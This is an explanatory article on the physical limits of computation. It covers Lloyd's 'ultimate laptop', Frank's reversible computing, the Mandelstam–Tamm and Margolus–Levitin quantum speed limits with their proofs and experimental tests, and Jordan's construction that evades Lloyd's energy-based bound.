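# Physical limits of computation: Seth Lloyd's ultimate laptop and Michael Frank's reversible computing

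## What counts as an operation, a bit and a loss of energy

The physical limits of computation are the bounds that the laws of physics place on every computer. A computer stores numbers as physical patterns, such as patterns of electric charge or magnetism, and calculates by changing them. Physics limits how quickly the patterns can change, how much information an object of a given size and energy can store, and how little heat the changes can give off. Heat is already a problem for engineers, because a chip can run only as fast as its cooling can carry heat away. The limits on speed and memory are much further off, and they matter mainly because no future technology can get past them.

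In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out the speed and memory limits of an imaginary computer of one kilogram and one litre, which he named the "ultimate laptop". He assumed that its builders had complete control of its matter and energy. He could calculate the limits without guessing at future technology because they come from a few constants of nature: the speed of light, Planck's constant (which sets the scale of quantum effects), the gravitational constant and Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperatures into energies). In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), he asked how many operations the universe can have performed since the big bang, and on how many bits.

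Michael Frank studies how to reduce the heat that computers produce. As a student in the 1990s he was interested in artificial intelligence, until he realised how much energy it would use. He turned instead to the question "What's the most efficient computer you can possibly build?", as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) quotes him. His answer is the reversible computer, which avoids discarding information so that its steps could run backwards as well as forwards. Frank's MIT thesis, *Reversibility for Efficient Computing* (1999), proves that full reversibility reduces efficiency in the models computer scientists traditionally use. In its analysis of models that include heat and other physical constraints, however, reversible machines are more efficient if they are large enough. Frank later taught in Florida. According to his research page, *Michael P. Frank*,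 he joined Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in August 2015 and had left by July 2024. FirstPrinciples reported that Vaire Computing, a start-up developing reversible chips, hired him that year.

### Bits and logic gates

A *bit* is a choice between two values, written 0 and 1. Any physical system with two distinguishable states, such as a wire at high or low voltage, can store one. A *logic gate* takes in one or more bits and outputs one or more bits by a fixed rule. The NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. The FANOUT gate copies one bit into two. Combining enough of these three gates can produce any function of bits.

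An *operation* here means one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit or applying one gate. It is far smaller than the additions and multiplications that manufacturers count when they advertise a computer's speed. In a deliberately generous estimate, Lloyd assumed that an ordinary computer in 2002 performed about 100,000 elementary operations per clock tick.

A truth table lists a gate's output for every possible input. NOT has two rows:

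| X | NOT X |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

AND has four:

| X | Y | X AND Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tables can also be read from right to left, to work out the inputs from the output. If a NOT gate gave 1, its input was 0. If an AND gate gave 1, both inputs were 1, but if it gave 0, the inputs could have been any of the other three pairs. When all four input pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry two bits of information, and someone who sees only the output is still missing about 1.2 bits of it on average. Ordinary addition loses information too, since a result of 4 might have come from 2 + 2 or from 1 + 3.

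Rolf Landauer introduced the term *logically irreversible* in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) for a device whose output does not uniquely determine its inputs. An operation is *logically reversible* if its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs, which is true of NOT but not of AND.

The *Toffoli gate*, named after the MIT computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, avoids the problem by adding a third bit, Z. It leaves X and Y unchanged, and flips Z only when both are 1.

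| X | Y | Z | X out | Y out | Z out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All eight output rows are different, so each output has exactly one possible input. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits. In the four rows where Z starts at 0, the final column is X AND Y, so the gate computes AND while keeping enough of the input to undo it. Lloyd points out that the same gate yields NOT if X and Y are both set to 1, and FANOUT if Y is 1 and Z is 0. Toffoli gates alone are therefore enough to build any computer. Each AND needs a fresh 0 and leaves behind copies of X and Y, which take up memory.

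Reversible gates need at least three bits to make an AND, for a reason Landauer gave. He also described a device with the Toffoli gate's truth table long before the gate had that name. Suppose a machine has N bits, and each step maps its 2ᴺ possible states one-to-one onto the same 2ᴺ states. Across all the states, every bit is 1 exactly half the time, so the rule that sets any one bit must also give 1 for half of its inputs. AND gives 1 for only a quarter. Among rules that depend on two bits or fewer, the only useful ones that qualify are keeping or flipping a bit, and "exclusive or" (1 when the two bits differ) with its opposite. No combination of these makes an AND. The Toffoli rule for Z qualifies because it gives 1 in four rows out of eight.

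Truth tables can mislead about which information a real circuit loses. In an ordinary chip, the wires that carry X and Y still carry them after an AND gate operates. The circuit loses information because it overwrites the bit that was on the output wire. An ordinary NOT gate also overwrites its output wire, so it loses information even though its truth table is reversible. Frank (2018), in *Back to the Future*, blames a good deal of confusion in the field on people who compare a gate's inputs with its outputs when they should compare the machine's old state with its new one. By that test, an AND gate loses nothing if it keeps its inputs and its output wire is certain to start at 0, which is also how a Toffoli gate computes AND without loss.

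### States, energy and entropy

To limit how fast operations can happen, we need to define when one has finished. Lloyd's example is the nucleus of an atom, whose spin can point up (for 0) or down (for 1). A magnetic field rotates the spin, and half a turn takes it from up to down. After a quarter turn, the spin points sideways and a measurement of up or down gives each answer half the time, so the flip isn't finished. Two states are *orthogonal* if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty, as it can with up and down. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), counted states as distinct only if they were orthogonal, and measured a system's speed by the number of mutually orthogonal states it can pass through per second.

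Margolus and Levitin's limit on that speed depends on the system's *average energy*, E. A quantum state can be a blend of several energy levels, and a measurement then finds each level with a certain probability. E is the average of those results, counted from the lowest energy the system can have, the energy of its ground state. For example, an equal blend of the ground state and a level two units above it has an average energy of one unit. Margolus and Levitin proved that a system needs at least a time h/4E to reach an orthogonal state, where h is Planck's constant.

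How much a system can store depends on how many states it can be in. Three bits can be in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states and m bits can be in 2ᵐ, so a system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. The logarithm is used because the numbers of states of two systems multiply while their storage capacities add. *Entropy* is the same logarithm in different units. It is S = k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so one bit of entropy is k ln 2.

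Lloyd uses "entropy" in two senses. To calculate how much the ultimate laptop can store, he uses its maximum entropy, which measures how many states it could occupy. But he also writes that the laptop's entropy stays at zero while it computes, because at any moment it is in one exact state that its operators could in principle work out. In this second sense, entropy measures what nobody knows about the state, which Frank calls "unknown information".

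*Temperature* is the amount of energy a body takes in per unit of entropy added to it. Adding one bit of entropy to surroundings at temperature T therefore takes kT ln 2 of energy, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (a warm room). This energy is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit releases.

### Energy held and energy dissipated

People often confuse the energy a machine *holds* with the energy it *dissipates*, or loses to its surroundings as heat.

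A pendulum with a one-kilogram bob, released from ten centimetres above its lowest point, has about one joule of energy, which passes back and forth between height and motion. This energy determines how fast the bob moves: 1.4 metres per second at the bottom, and twice that if it starts four times as high. If air resistance and friction turn one per cent of the energy into heat on each swing, a push that adds a hundredth of a joule per swing keeps the pendulum going. Someone who stopped the bob at the bottom every time and lifted it back up by hand would use the full joule per swing for the same motion.

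Each wire in a chip is a small *capacitor*, a store of electric charge. It holds an energy of ½CV², where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and V is its voltage. Frank explains in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005) that a conventional circuit turns this much energy into heat whenever it switches the wire. A different circuit could move the charge through a coil to another capacitor and later bring it back, and lose only a little of the energy.

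Engineers also can't shrink the stored energy indefinitely. Random thermal motion has a typical energy of kT, and a signal that holds not much more than this will flip by accident. Frank considers about 100 kT a comfortable level, where the chance of an accidental flip is around 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A machine that discards its signal energy at each step must therefore give off roughly 100 kT of heat per operation. If a machine recovers the energy instead, Frank says, there is no known minimum fraction that it must lose.

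The energy a chip dissipates determines its electricity bill and how much cooling it needs. Frank uses the identity that operations per second equal operations per joule dissipated times joules dissipated per second. A chip that loses 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation and has cooling for 100 watts can therefore perform 10¹⁷ operations per second. Halving the loss per operation doubles the speed that the same cooling supports. The energy the chip holds does not appear in this identity, whereas it is the only energy in the Margolus–Levitin bound. Lloyd says that the energy invested in flipping a bit "need not be dissipated". The laptop paper describes it as borrowed from a battery and returned once the operation is over.

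The open part of Frank's question is how close a real machine could come to recovering all the energy it uses. In an interview with MIRI, *Mike Frank on reversible computing*, he pictures the state of a computer as a polished ball coasting along a channel through a solid block, where the twists of the channel represent the steps of the computation. Frank expected that a system could be built in which the ball takes many turns and keeps most of its energy, but he said this was still the fundamental open question in his field. He also thought the engineering was far harder than the field's early enthusiasts had supposed.

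### A short chronology

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Frank found only a brief remark in a lecture, with no analysis behind it. Landauer, at IBM, corrected the claim in 1961 by attributing the heat to operations that lose information. The following year Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum uncertainty to propose a maximum rate of information processing per kilogram of matter. Critics later objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

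Charles Bennett proved in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) that a general-purpose computer can be logically reversible at every step. Landauer, his older colleague at IBM, had believed that practical computers could not do without irreversible steps. The French mathematician Yves Lecerf had found reversible programming before Bennett but treated it as pure mathematics, and in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), Bennett suspects that this is why few people noticed. At MIT, Edward Fredkin and Toffoli then designed a system of logic around the reversibility of physical laws, which they set out in full in *Conservative Logic* (1982).

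Norman Margolus came out of the same MIT group. In 1998 he and Lev Levitin published the theorem that Lloyd used two years later to set the speed limit for the ultimate laptop. Frank joined the group in 1996, and in his thesis he thanked Margolus and his adviser, Tom Knight, for guidance in all areas of the research.

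## How energy limits the speed of computation

A quantum system with one exact energy never changes measurably, so an isolated atom in its ground state stays as it is. To change, a system must be in a superposition of at least two energy levels, and the further apart the levels are, the faster it can change. A fast computer therefore needs energy, and there are two main theorems about how much. The older one uses the spread of the system's energy, and the Margolus–Levitin bound uses the average.

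### The spread in energy

A system's energy spread, ΔE, is the standard deviation of the results that measurements of its energy would give. In 1945 the Soviet physicists Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm proved that a system needs a time of at least h/(4ΔE) to reach a state orthogonal to its initial one.

Mandelstam and Tamm's theorem gave a definite meaning to Werner Heisenberg's 1927 claim that the uncertainty in a system's energy multiplied by an uncertainty in time is at least about ħ (Planck's constant divided by 2π). It was unclear what the uncertainty in time meant. *Quantum speed limits* (Deffner and Campbell, 2017) recounts how Einstein attacked the relation by imagining a box of light with a shutter that opens at an exact moment. Weighing the box would show how much energy had escaped, so an experimenter would know both the energy and the time exactly. Niels Bohr found an answer,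 but it relied on the effect of gravity on clocks, which a puzzle about ordinary quantum mechanics shouldn't need. Mandelstam and Tamm realised that the time in the relation is the time a system takes to change.

Their proof starts from the general uncertainty relation, which limits how fast the average of any measurable quantity A can change to at most 2ΔE·ΔA/ħ, where ΔA is the spread in A. Let A be 1 if a measurement finds the system in its starting state and 0 if it doesn't. The average of A is then the probability P of finding the system in that state, and the spread is √(P(1 − P)). So P, which starts at 1, can't fall faster than (2ΔE/ħ)√(P(1 − P)). If we write P as cos²θ, then θ starts at 0 and grows no faster than ΔE/ħ. The system reaches an orthogonal state when P is 0, which means that θ has grown to π/2. That takes at least πħ/2ΔE, or h/4ΔE.

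The Mandelstam–Tamm bound alone doesn't limit the speed of a computer with a fixed amount of energy, because a system can have a small average energy and a large spread in energy. Suppose a system has one chance in a million of being a million units above its ground state, and is otherwise in the ground state. Its average energy is one unit, but its spread is about 1,000 units. If we made the upper level higher and proportionally less likely, the average would stay the same, but the spread would grow without limit and the minimum time would shrink towards zero.

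This system never reaches an orthogonal state, since it always stays almost entirely in its ground state. The theorem is true but doesn't help here, and for half a century nobody proved a limit that depended on average energy alone.

### The proof from the average energy

Margolus and Levitin closed the gap with a proof that needs only some trigonometry. We can picture each energy level as a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to the level's energy. After a time t, the hand for a level of energy Eₙ has turned through the angle xₙ = Eₙt/ħ. Energies are measured from the ground state, so its hand stands still. The length of each hand, pₙ, is the probability that a measurement would find the system at that level, so the lengths add up to 1.

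Now lay the hands end to end. The distance from the start of the first hand to the tip of the last is the *overlap* between the system's starting state and its state at time t. At the beginning all the hands point the same way and the overlap is 1. The two states are orthogonal when the hands lead back to where they started, which requires both the horizontal and the vertical distances to cancel:

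Σ pₙ cos xₙ = 0 and Σ pₙ sin xₙ = 0

The proof uses an inequality that holds for every x of zero or more:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

The two sides are equal at x = 0 and x = π, and everywhere else the left side is larger. We can apply this to each hand, multiply by the hand's length and add up the results. The pₙ add up to 1, and the average of Eₙ is E, so the sum is

Σ pₙ cos xₙ ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ) − (2/π) Σ pₙ sin xₙ

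When the system reaches an orthogonal state, both sums are zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, or 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. The time t must therefore be at least h/4E.

The proof also shows why a very high energy level with a small probability doesn't help. Its hand spins fast, but the hand must be short to keep the average energy the same, and a short hand can't cancel a long one that is standing still.

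Margolus and Levitin also described states that do become orthogonal even though their energy spread is far larger than their average energy. An example is a system that is nearly always in an equal blend of the energy levels at 0 and 1 unit, but has one chance in 20,000 of being in an equal blend of the levels at 10,000 and 10,001 units. Its average energy is one unit and its spread is about 71. It takes twice as long to reach an orthogonal state as the Margolus–Levitin minimum, and about 140 times as long as the Mandelstam–Tamm minimum.

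The cosine inequality also identifies the fastest possible state. To reach an orthogonal state in exactly h/4E, every hand must have turned through either 0 or π by then, because the two sides are equal only at those angles. The fastest state is therefore a blend of the ground state, at energy 0, and a level at 2E, in equal parts so that their two hands cancel. After h/4E the upper level's hand points backwards, and after another h/4E the system is back where it began. Its energy spread equals its average energy, so it meets both bounds exactly.

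The nuclear spin from the previous section is such a system. When its up and down states are equal blends of its two energy levels in a magnetic field, its average energy above the ground state is its magnetic moment times the strength of the field. For a proton in a field of one tesla that is 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶ joules, so half a turn takes about 12 nanoseconds, exactly the minimum. Lloyd concluded from cases like this that the small quantum computers of 2000 already ran at the limit, and *Natural Intelligence* (2025) says the same of today's machines. This counts only the energy of the interaction that flips the bit, not the far larger energy of the nucleus's mass.

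### Long sequences of states

The fastest state only swings back and forth between two states, whereas a computer usually has to pass through many different ones. For a system that cycles through N mutually orthogonal states at a steady pace, Margolus and Levitin proved that each step takes at least

((N − 1)/N) × h/2E

The minimum time per step is h/4E for a cycle of two states, h/3E for three and 0.45 h/E for ten, and it approaches h/2E for long cycles. A long sequence can therefore run at no more than about 2E/h states per second, half the maximum rate for switching between two states.

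This is because more states need more energy levels. If the system returns to its starting state after a time T, the phase of each occupied level must have made a whole number of turns, so the levels are multiples of h/T. For N evenly spaced moments in the cycle to give mutually orthogonal states, the probability must be divided equally among N levels. The lowest-energy choice is the lowest N levels, from 0 to N − 1 times h/T. Their average is half the highest, and since T is N steps long, this gives the formula above.

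Real objects don't have evenly spaced energy levels, but a large object can still run through a long sequence of very nearly orthogonal states at a rate of 2E/h if the probability of each level is proportional to the gap between it and the next one up. This rate is about 3 × 10³³ states per second per joule. Margolus and Levitin also showed that dividing the energy among separate large subsystems leaves the total rate unchanged.

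*Mechanical Systems that are both Classical and Quantum* (2008) illustrates the link between energy and speed with a particle that moves along a box. If the particle is spread evenly over the whole box, shifting it makes no difference, and its energy can be very low. If it is concentrated in a sharp peak, even a small shift puts it in a distinct state, but this takes more energy. In *The finite-state character of physical dynamics* (2011), Margolus went further and argued that energy can be defined as a count of the distinct states possible in a given time, and momentum as the corresponding count over a distance.

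The number of distinct states a system passes through depends on the observer's motion. An atom at rest in its ground state never changes, but an observer flying past sees it move through a series of distinct positions. To avoid counting this as computation, Margolus and Levitin proposed counting only the states seen by an observer who moves along with the system.

### From one gate to one kilogram

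To get from a single system to a whole computer, Lloyd added up the gates. A gate with average energy Eᵢ takes at least πħ/2Eᵢ per operation, which is the same as h/4Eᵢ. It can therefore perform at most 2Eᵢ/πħ operations per second. The sum over all gates is

2E/πħ = 4E/h

where E is now the energy of all the gates together. NOT attains this rate, as the spin shows. AND and FANOUT can too when a Toffoli gate performs them, because flipping its third bit is again a swing between two states. Operations that cycle through more states run at up to half the rate.

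The total number of operations per second doesn't depend on how the designer divides the energy among the gates. If a thousand gates each had a thousandth of the energy, each would run a thousand times more slowly than a single gate with all of it. Dividing the energy does reduce the computer's overall energy spread. For N equal gates, the average energies add up to N times that of one gate, but independent spreads combine to only √N times that of one gate. The energy spread of a highly parallel computer is therefore much smaller than its average energy.

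Lloyd's total depends on the assumption that each gate has its own share of the energy and each operation takes its bits to an orthogonal state. Stephen Jordan later constructed a counterexample, a quantum computation that avoids this assumption.

The most energy a one-kilogram computer could have is its entire mass converted by E = mc², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. Multiplying by 4/h gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, the speed of the ultimate laptop. If the machine has to run through long sequences of distinct states, the limit is half that, about 2.7 × 10⁵⁰. Quoted limits per joule differ by the same factor of two, with 6 × 10³³ operations per second for flipping bits back and forth and 3 × 10³³ for long sequences.

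A computer could use all of its energy, mc², only if its builders could turn every particle in it into energy and direct that energy into its gates. Ordinary computers leave nearly all of their energy in the mass of their atoms, and they use billions of electrons to store a bit when one would be enough. Lloyd acknowledged that this redundancy makes them reliable and easier to manufacture, but pointed out that physics does not require it.

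### Bremermann's earlier figure

In 1962, Bremermann conjectured that no system, living or artificial, could process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram, a figure known as Bremermann's limit. He used it to argue that speed alone would not solve problems with huge numbers of possibilities. For example, no machine could go through all the possible sequences of moves in chess, which he put at about 10¹²⁰.

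Hans Bremermann supposed that a computer represents information by energy levels and has to measure them to read it. He took the uncertainty relation to mean that a measurement lasting a time Δt can only distinguish levels that differ by at least h/Δt. A computer with energy mc² could then have at most mc²Δt/h distinguishable units, each representing one bit, and could process mc²/h bits per second. He rounded the result up, but the unrounded value is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure.

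The critics were right that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation, since Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown in 1961 that a precise measurement of energy needn't take a long time. Bremermann later based another argument on Claude Shannon's formula for how much information a noisy channel can carry, which gave about 3.8 mc²/h. Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, list objections to this argument too. It used a classical formula to reach a quantum result, and it equated the noise in the channel with the uncertainty in energy for reasons that are hard to follow.

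All these figures are so close because any limit that depends only on a machine's energy must be some number times E/h, energy divided by Planck's constant. No other combination of the two is a rate per second. The dispute was about whether such a limit exists, what it limits and what the number is.

Bekenstein and Schiffer thought that better arguments had partly vindicated Bremermann. They proved that a signal can carry at most E/h bits per second if E is the maximum energy available for the signal. If E is the average energy instead, they found that some very weak signals can exceed the limit. Their proof is about sending information, whereas the Margolus–Levitin bound applies directly to the steps of a computation. *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production* (2019) later connected the two subjects by deriving limits like Bremermann's from the quantum speed limit,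 without his plausibility arguments.

### Combining the bounds

A system has both an average energy and a spread, so it must obey both theorems, and its minimum time is the longer of h/4E and h/4ΔE. For years, authors assumed that this limit was the best possible without showing that systems could reach it. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) proved in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* that a system can reach the combined limit only if its spread equals its average energy, and that the equal blend of two levels is the only state that does so (apart from trivial variations). For any other ratio of spread to average, some states come arbitrarily close to the limit without reaching it.

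Adding a third level produces states whose spread is larger than their average energy. Half of the probability is in the ground state, nearly all of the rest is at a level E₁, and a tiny remainder is at an odd multiple of E₁, perhaps 1,001 times as high. When the hand for E₁ has made half a turn, the third hand has made 500 and a half turns, so the two point the same way and the hands still cancel. A small enough remainder barely changes the average energy but adds substantially to the spread. The higher the third level, the closer the state comes to h/4E.

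Levitin and Toffoli also concluded that no *mixed* state, meaning a set of possible states with a probability for each, attains the limit. Their proof assumes that the ground state is unique. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every kind of system that attains the Margolus–Levitin bound, including systems in mixed states. A mixture that gives every possible state of the system some probability never attains it.

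A different limit applies when the energy has a maximum, as it does in most quantum computers, where each bit has only two levels. *Quantum Speed Limit for States with a Bounded Energy Spectrum* (Ness, Alberti and Sagi, 2022) proves that if the highest occupied level is E_max, the minimum time is also at least h/[4(E_max − E)]. The proof is Margolus and Levitin's with time reversed and energies measured down from E_max. A two-level bit therefore has the same minimum time when its average energy is four fifths of the maximum as when it is one fifth. Together, the two limits allow the highest speed when the average energy is halfway between the levels. The fastest two-level state already has this average, so the additional limit does not slow Lloyd's gates.

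All three bounds assume that the system's energy levels stay fixed while its state changes, but in many quantum gates outside control alters the levels. Levitin and Toffoli note that the Margolus–Levitin bound also covers externally driven gates, as they had shown earlier with a colleague.

### Experiments

For many years, experiments tested the bounds only on systems that behave as if they had two levels, where the two older bounds give the same minimum time. Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, tested both at once on a many-level system, a caesium atom in a trap made of light. Most states never become fully orthogonal to their starting state, so the experimenters used versions of the bounds that cover partial changes. The angle θ from Mandelstam and Tamm's proof can be at most ΔEt/ħ, and the average energy limits it to about √(πEt/2ħ).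 The first limit grows in proportion to time and the second with its square root, so the first is always stricter at short times. If ΔE is larger than E, the second becomes stricter later, which is the crossover the team wanted to see.

The team, from the Technion in Israel and the University of Bonn, loaded about 20 atoms into a row of traps 433 nanometres apart, so sparsely that two atoms almost never shared a trap. They cooled the atoms close to absolute zero, which put about 96 per cent of them in the lowest level of vibration along the row. A laser pulse as short as 45 nanoseconds then put each atom into an equal blend of two internal states. In one state, the trap's centre was shifted to one side, so the atom began to slide toward it. In the other, the trap was unchanged and the atom stayed in its starting state, which served as a reference. After a chosen time, a second pulse made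 the two parts of the blend interfere, and the sharpness of the interference gave the overlap between the sliding state and the starting one.

The team used the same data to work out E from how the interference pattern drifted in the first moments, and ΔE from how its sharpness began to fade. They tried 34 combinations of sideways shift and starting vibration, with shifts of up to half the distance between traps, and every set of measurements stayed within both limits.

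In most of the 34 cases, only the energy spread mattered. The crossover appeared in a few cases where the atom started in its lowest level and the shift was small. It was clear at shifts of about 17 and 35 nanometres but absent at 69. A small shift leaves the atom mostly in its lowest level, with a slight chance of being in the next one, so its energy spread is larger than its average energy. A large shift excites many levels well above the lowest, so the average is larger than the spread.

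The atoms came surprisingly close to the Mandelstam–Tamm limit, even though only two-level systems can meet it. For nearly all but the smallest shifts, θ was only about 5 per cent below the maximum the limit allows at half of the minimum time. The support for the Margolus–Levitin bound is narrower. An atom with a small shift never comes near an orthogonal state, so the experiment tested the bound on partial changes, and at tiny energies. The lowest levels of the trap were about 4 × 10⁻²⁹ joules apart, some 45 orders of magnitude below the energy of the ultimate laptop, so for the laptop we have to rely on the proof of the bound.

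*Testing the unified bounds of the quantum speed limit* (2024) reports a test of all three bounds, including the one for systems with a maximum energy, in a superconducting circuit. The experimenters used states with two, three and an unlimited number of energy levels.

*Implementation of multiparticle quantum speed limits on observables* (2025) describes an experiment that used one and two photons to test how fast measured quantities can change. The photons passed through quartz of adjustable thickness, which set how long each one evolved. In theory, N independent particles can change up to √N times as fast as one, and N *entangled* particles, whose states are linked so that none has a state of its own, up to N times as fast. The measurements confirmed that adding a second particle and entangling the two both raise the speed.

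Entanglement doesn't raise Lloyd's limit on total operations per second. If N entangled bits act as a single two-level system with all the energy, they flip N times as fast as they would separately with the energy divided equally among them. But each joint flip counts as only one operation, so the total rate is the same.

*A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (2026) extends the bound from quantum states to the averages of measured quantities, so that the system's mean energy limits how far such an average can move.

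## Whether energy alone caps the speed of computation

Lloyd's limit of 4E/h operations per second follows from the Margolus–Levitin bound only if every operation takes the machine to an orthogonal state. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, call this a "crucial extra assumption" and explain that Lloyd made it because he was considering ordinary logic gates, which act on bits that are definitely 0 or 1. Any two different settings of such bits are orthogonal, so a gate that changes a bit takes the machine to an orthogonal state.

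Quantum computers use *qubits*, which can be in superpositions of 0 and 1, so their gates don't have to produce orthogonal states. In practice, the states before and after a gate are usually close to orthogonal. Jordan (2017) roughly estimates in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that if 20 qubits are in a random state, the overlap between the states before and after a gate on one of them is typically about a thousandth. Stopping at a nearly orthogonal state doesn't save much time. By Cottrell and Montero's formula, reducing the overlap to 0.1 takes at least 88 per cent of h/4E.

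Lloyd's limit fails for gates that barely change the state. If a spin takes h/4E to make half a turn, it makes a thousandth of that half turn in a thousandth of the time, so counting each small turn as a gate would give a rate a thousand times Lloyd's limit. Cottrell and Montero know of no useful speed limit for such gates. This matters for black holes, which some theorists had described as computers running at exactly Lloyd's limit. Cottrell and Montero found that if a large black hole performs its gates one after another, each gate must barely change the state, so Lloyd's argument doesn't apply.

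One could fairly object that, in ordinary computing, a thousandth of a turn isn't a whole operation. Jordan's counterexample is harder to dismiss because it uses ordinary, full-sized gates.

### Jordan's construction

Jordan started from a quantum computer design that Richard Feynman published in 1985. The machine has a memory and a *clock register*, a set of qubits that records how many gates of the program have run. Its interactions allow only two moves. The clock can advance from x − 1 to x while gate x acts on the memory, or it can go back from x to x − 1 while the reverse gate undoes the change. Whenever the clock reads x, the memory holds the result of the first x gates. The interactions never change, so nobody has to switch the gates on and off. Mathematically, the clock moves like a particle hopping along a row of sites, one for each reading.

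If the clock starts at a single definite reading, each step takes the machine to an orthogonal state. Jordan instead starts the clock in a *wave packet*, a superposition of many neighbouring readings that travels along the row. Suppose the packet covers 1,000 readings equally. When it moves forward by one, it still covers 999 of the same readings, each paired with the same memory contents. The overlap between the old state and the new one is therefore 0.999, even if every gate drastically changes the memory. The packet takes 1,000 steps to leave all its original readings and reach an orthogonal state.

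A wide packet could start with some of the gates already done. To prevent this, Jordan adds G idle steps before a program of G gates and another G after it, and makes the packet about G readings wide. The packet starts on the first set of idle steps, where the memory still holds the input, and ends on the last set, where the memory holds the finished result. The full sequence is 3G steps long, or about three packet widths, so the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is.

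Such a low energy makes the time of each gate very uncertain, but the gates still run in order because the uncertainties are linked. The clock can't reach 8 without passing through 7. Jordan notes that Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer may have anticipated this in a 1985 conjecture.

If the interactions have a fixed strength, the average energy of the packet falls as 1/G² and the time it takes to cross the row grows as G². A program ten times as long therefore runs at a tenth of the clock speed with a hundredth of the energy, so its ratio of clock speed to energy is ten times higher. G can be arbitrarily large, so this ratio has no upper limit. The energy spread also falls as 1/G², so a limit based on the spread fails too.

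In Jordan's worked example, a program of G gates has 2G idle steps on each side, to leave room for the packet to broaden as it travels. A measurement at the end has at least an 88 per cent chance of finding that all G gates have run. By Lloyd's formula, a machine with the packet's energy could perform only about 46 operations in the time this takes, whatever the value of G.

Jordan writes the Margolus–Levitin bound as h/2E, where the original has h/4E. The factor of two doesn't matter because the ratio grows without limit.

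### What the construction costs

In the simplest version, each clock reading has its own qubit, so a clock for a million steps needs about a million qubits. Jordan can shrink the clock by representing each reading as a pattern of several 1s, but then more qubits have to interact at once. With two 1s per reading, about 1,400 qubits can count to a million, but six qubits have to interact at once instead of four. Ordinary binary would need only 20 qubits, but 22 would have to interact at once, which Jordan considers unrealistic in most circumstances.

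Jordan also found a layout on a flat surface in which only nearby qubits interact. The clock qubits wind back and forth between columns of memory qubits, and extra gates carry the data from one column to the next. He left open whether a compressed clock could work in such a layout.

The strength of the interactions is the most serious restriction. At a fixed strength, a longer program runs more slowly, and the machine beats Lloyd's limit only because its energy falls even faster than its speed. For the clock speed to grow at constant energy, the interactions would have to strengthen in proportion to G². Jordan doesn't know whether any design could reach unlimited speed with both its energy and its interactions bounded, so a limit on interaction strength might restore a speed limit. He also designed a packet that keeps its shape and a constant clock speed as G grows. Its energy spread falls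 as 1/G, but its average energy stays well above the ground state, so it exceeds only a speed limit based on that spread.

The machine also has to stay isolated, because reading the clock midway would collapse the packet to a single reading, which has far more energy. Jordan considers it an open question whether such a machine could tolerate noise and imperfect construction.

Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed. He argues that deriving a limit requires assumptions about space as well as energy, namely a maximum density of qubits and a maximum signal speed. If neighbouring qubits are 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, roughly the size of an atom, light takes 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between them, and a gate that acts on both can't be faster. A gate on two qubits far apart in a large machine takes much longer. In a cube of a billion qubits, the average distance between two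 qubits is about a thousand times the distance between neighbours.

Energy may still limit speed by limiting how densely qubits can be packed. Jordan and two colleagues had shown, for simple theories of particle physics, that a computer can accurately simulate collisions of total energy E with grid points about ħc/E apart, where c is the speed of light. This suggests that experiments at that energy can't make use of qubits packed more closely. Light takes a time of ħ/E to cross that gap, so a gate between neighbours would obey a limit much like Lloyd's, but one set by the travel time of light. At the most extreme densities, gravity limits information through the Bekenstein bound. Jordan warns against simply combining that bound with the speed of light, because it may not be clear what counts as a nearby qubit when quantum gravity matters.

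### A limit for quantum search

Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, derives an energy limit for finding a secret key among N possibilities, which a quantum computer can do in about √N steps. The derivation does not assume that each step reaches an orthogonal state. Some quantum search methods reach one only when they arrive at the answer, so the Margolus–Levitin bound hardly restricts them.

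Riedinger considers a closed machine that runs on a battery. Because a battery's energy has very little relative spread, he argues, the battery must supply enough work to reach the highest energy level present in the machine's state, however improbable that level is. From this he finds that the work supplied multiplied by the running time must be at least about ħ√N. He also describes a machine that reaches this limit by letting the starting state evolve into the answer under a constant interaction, without switching any gates. This makes it π times as fast as an optimised sequence of gates with the same work.

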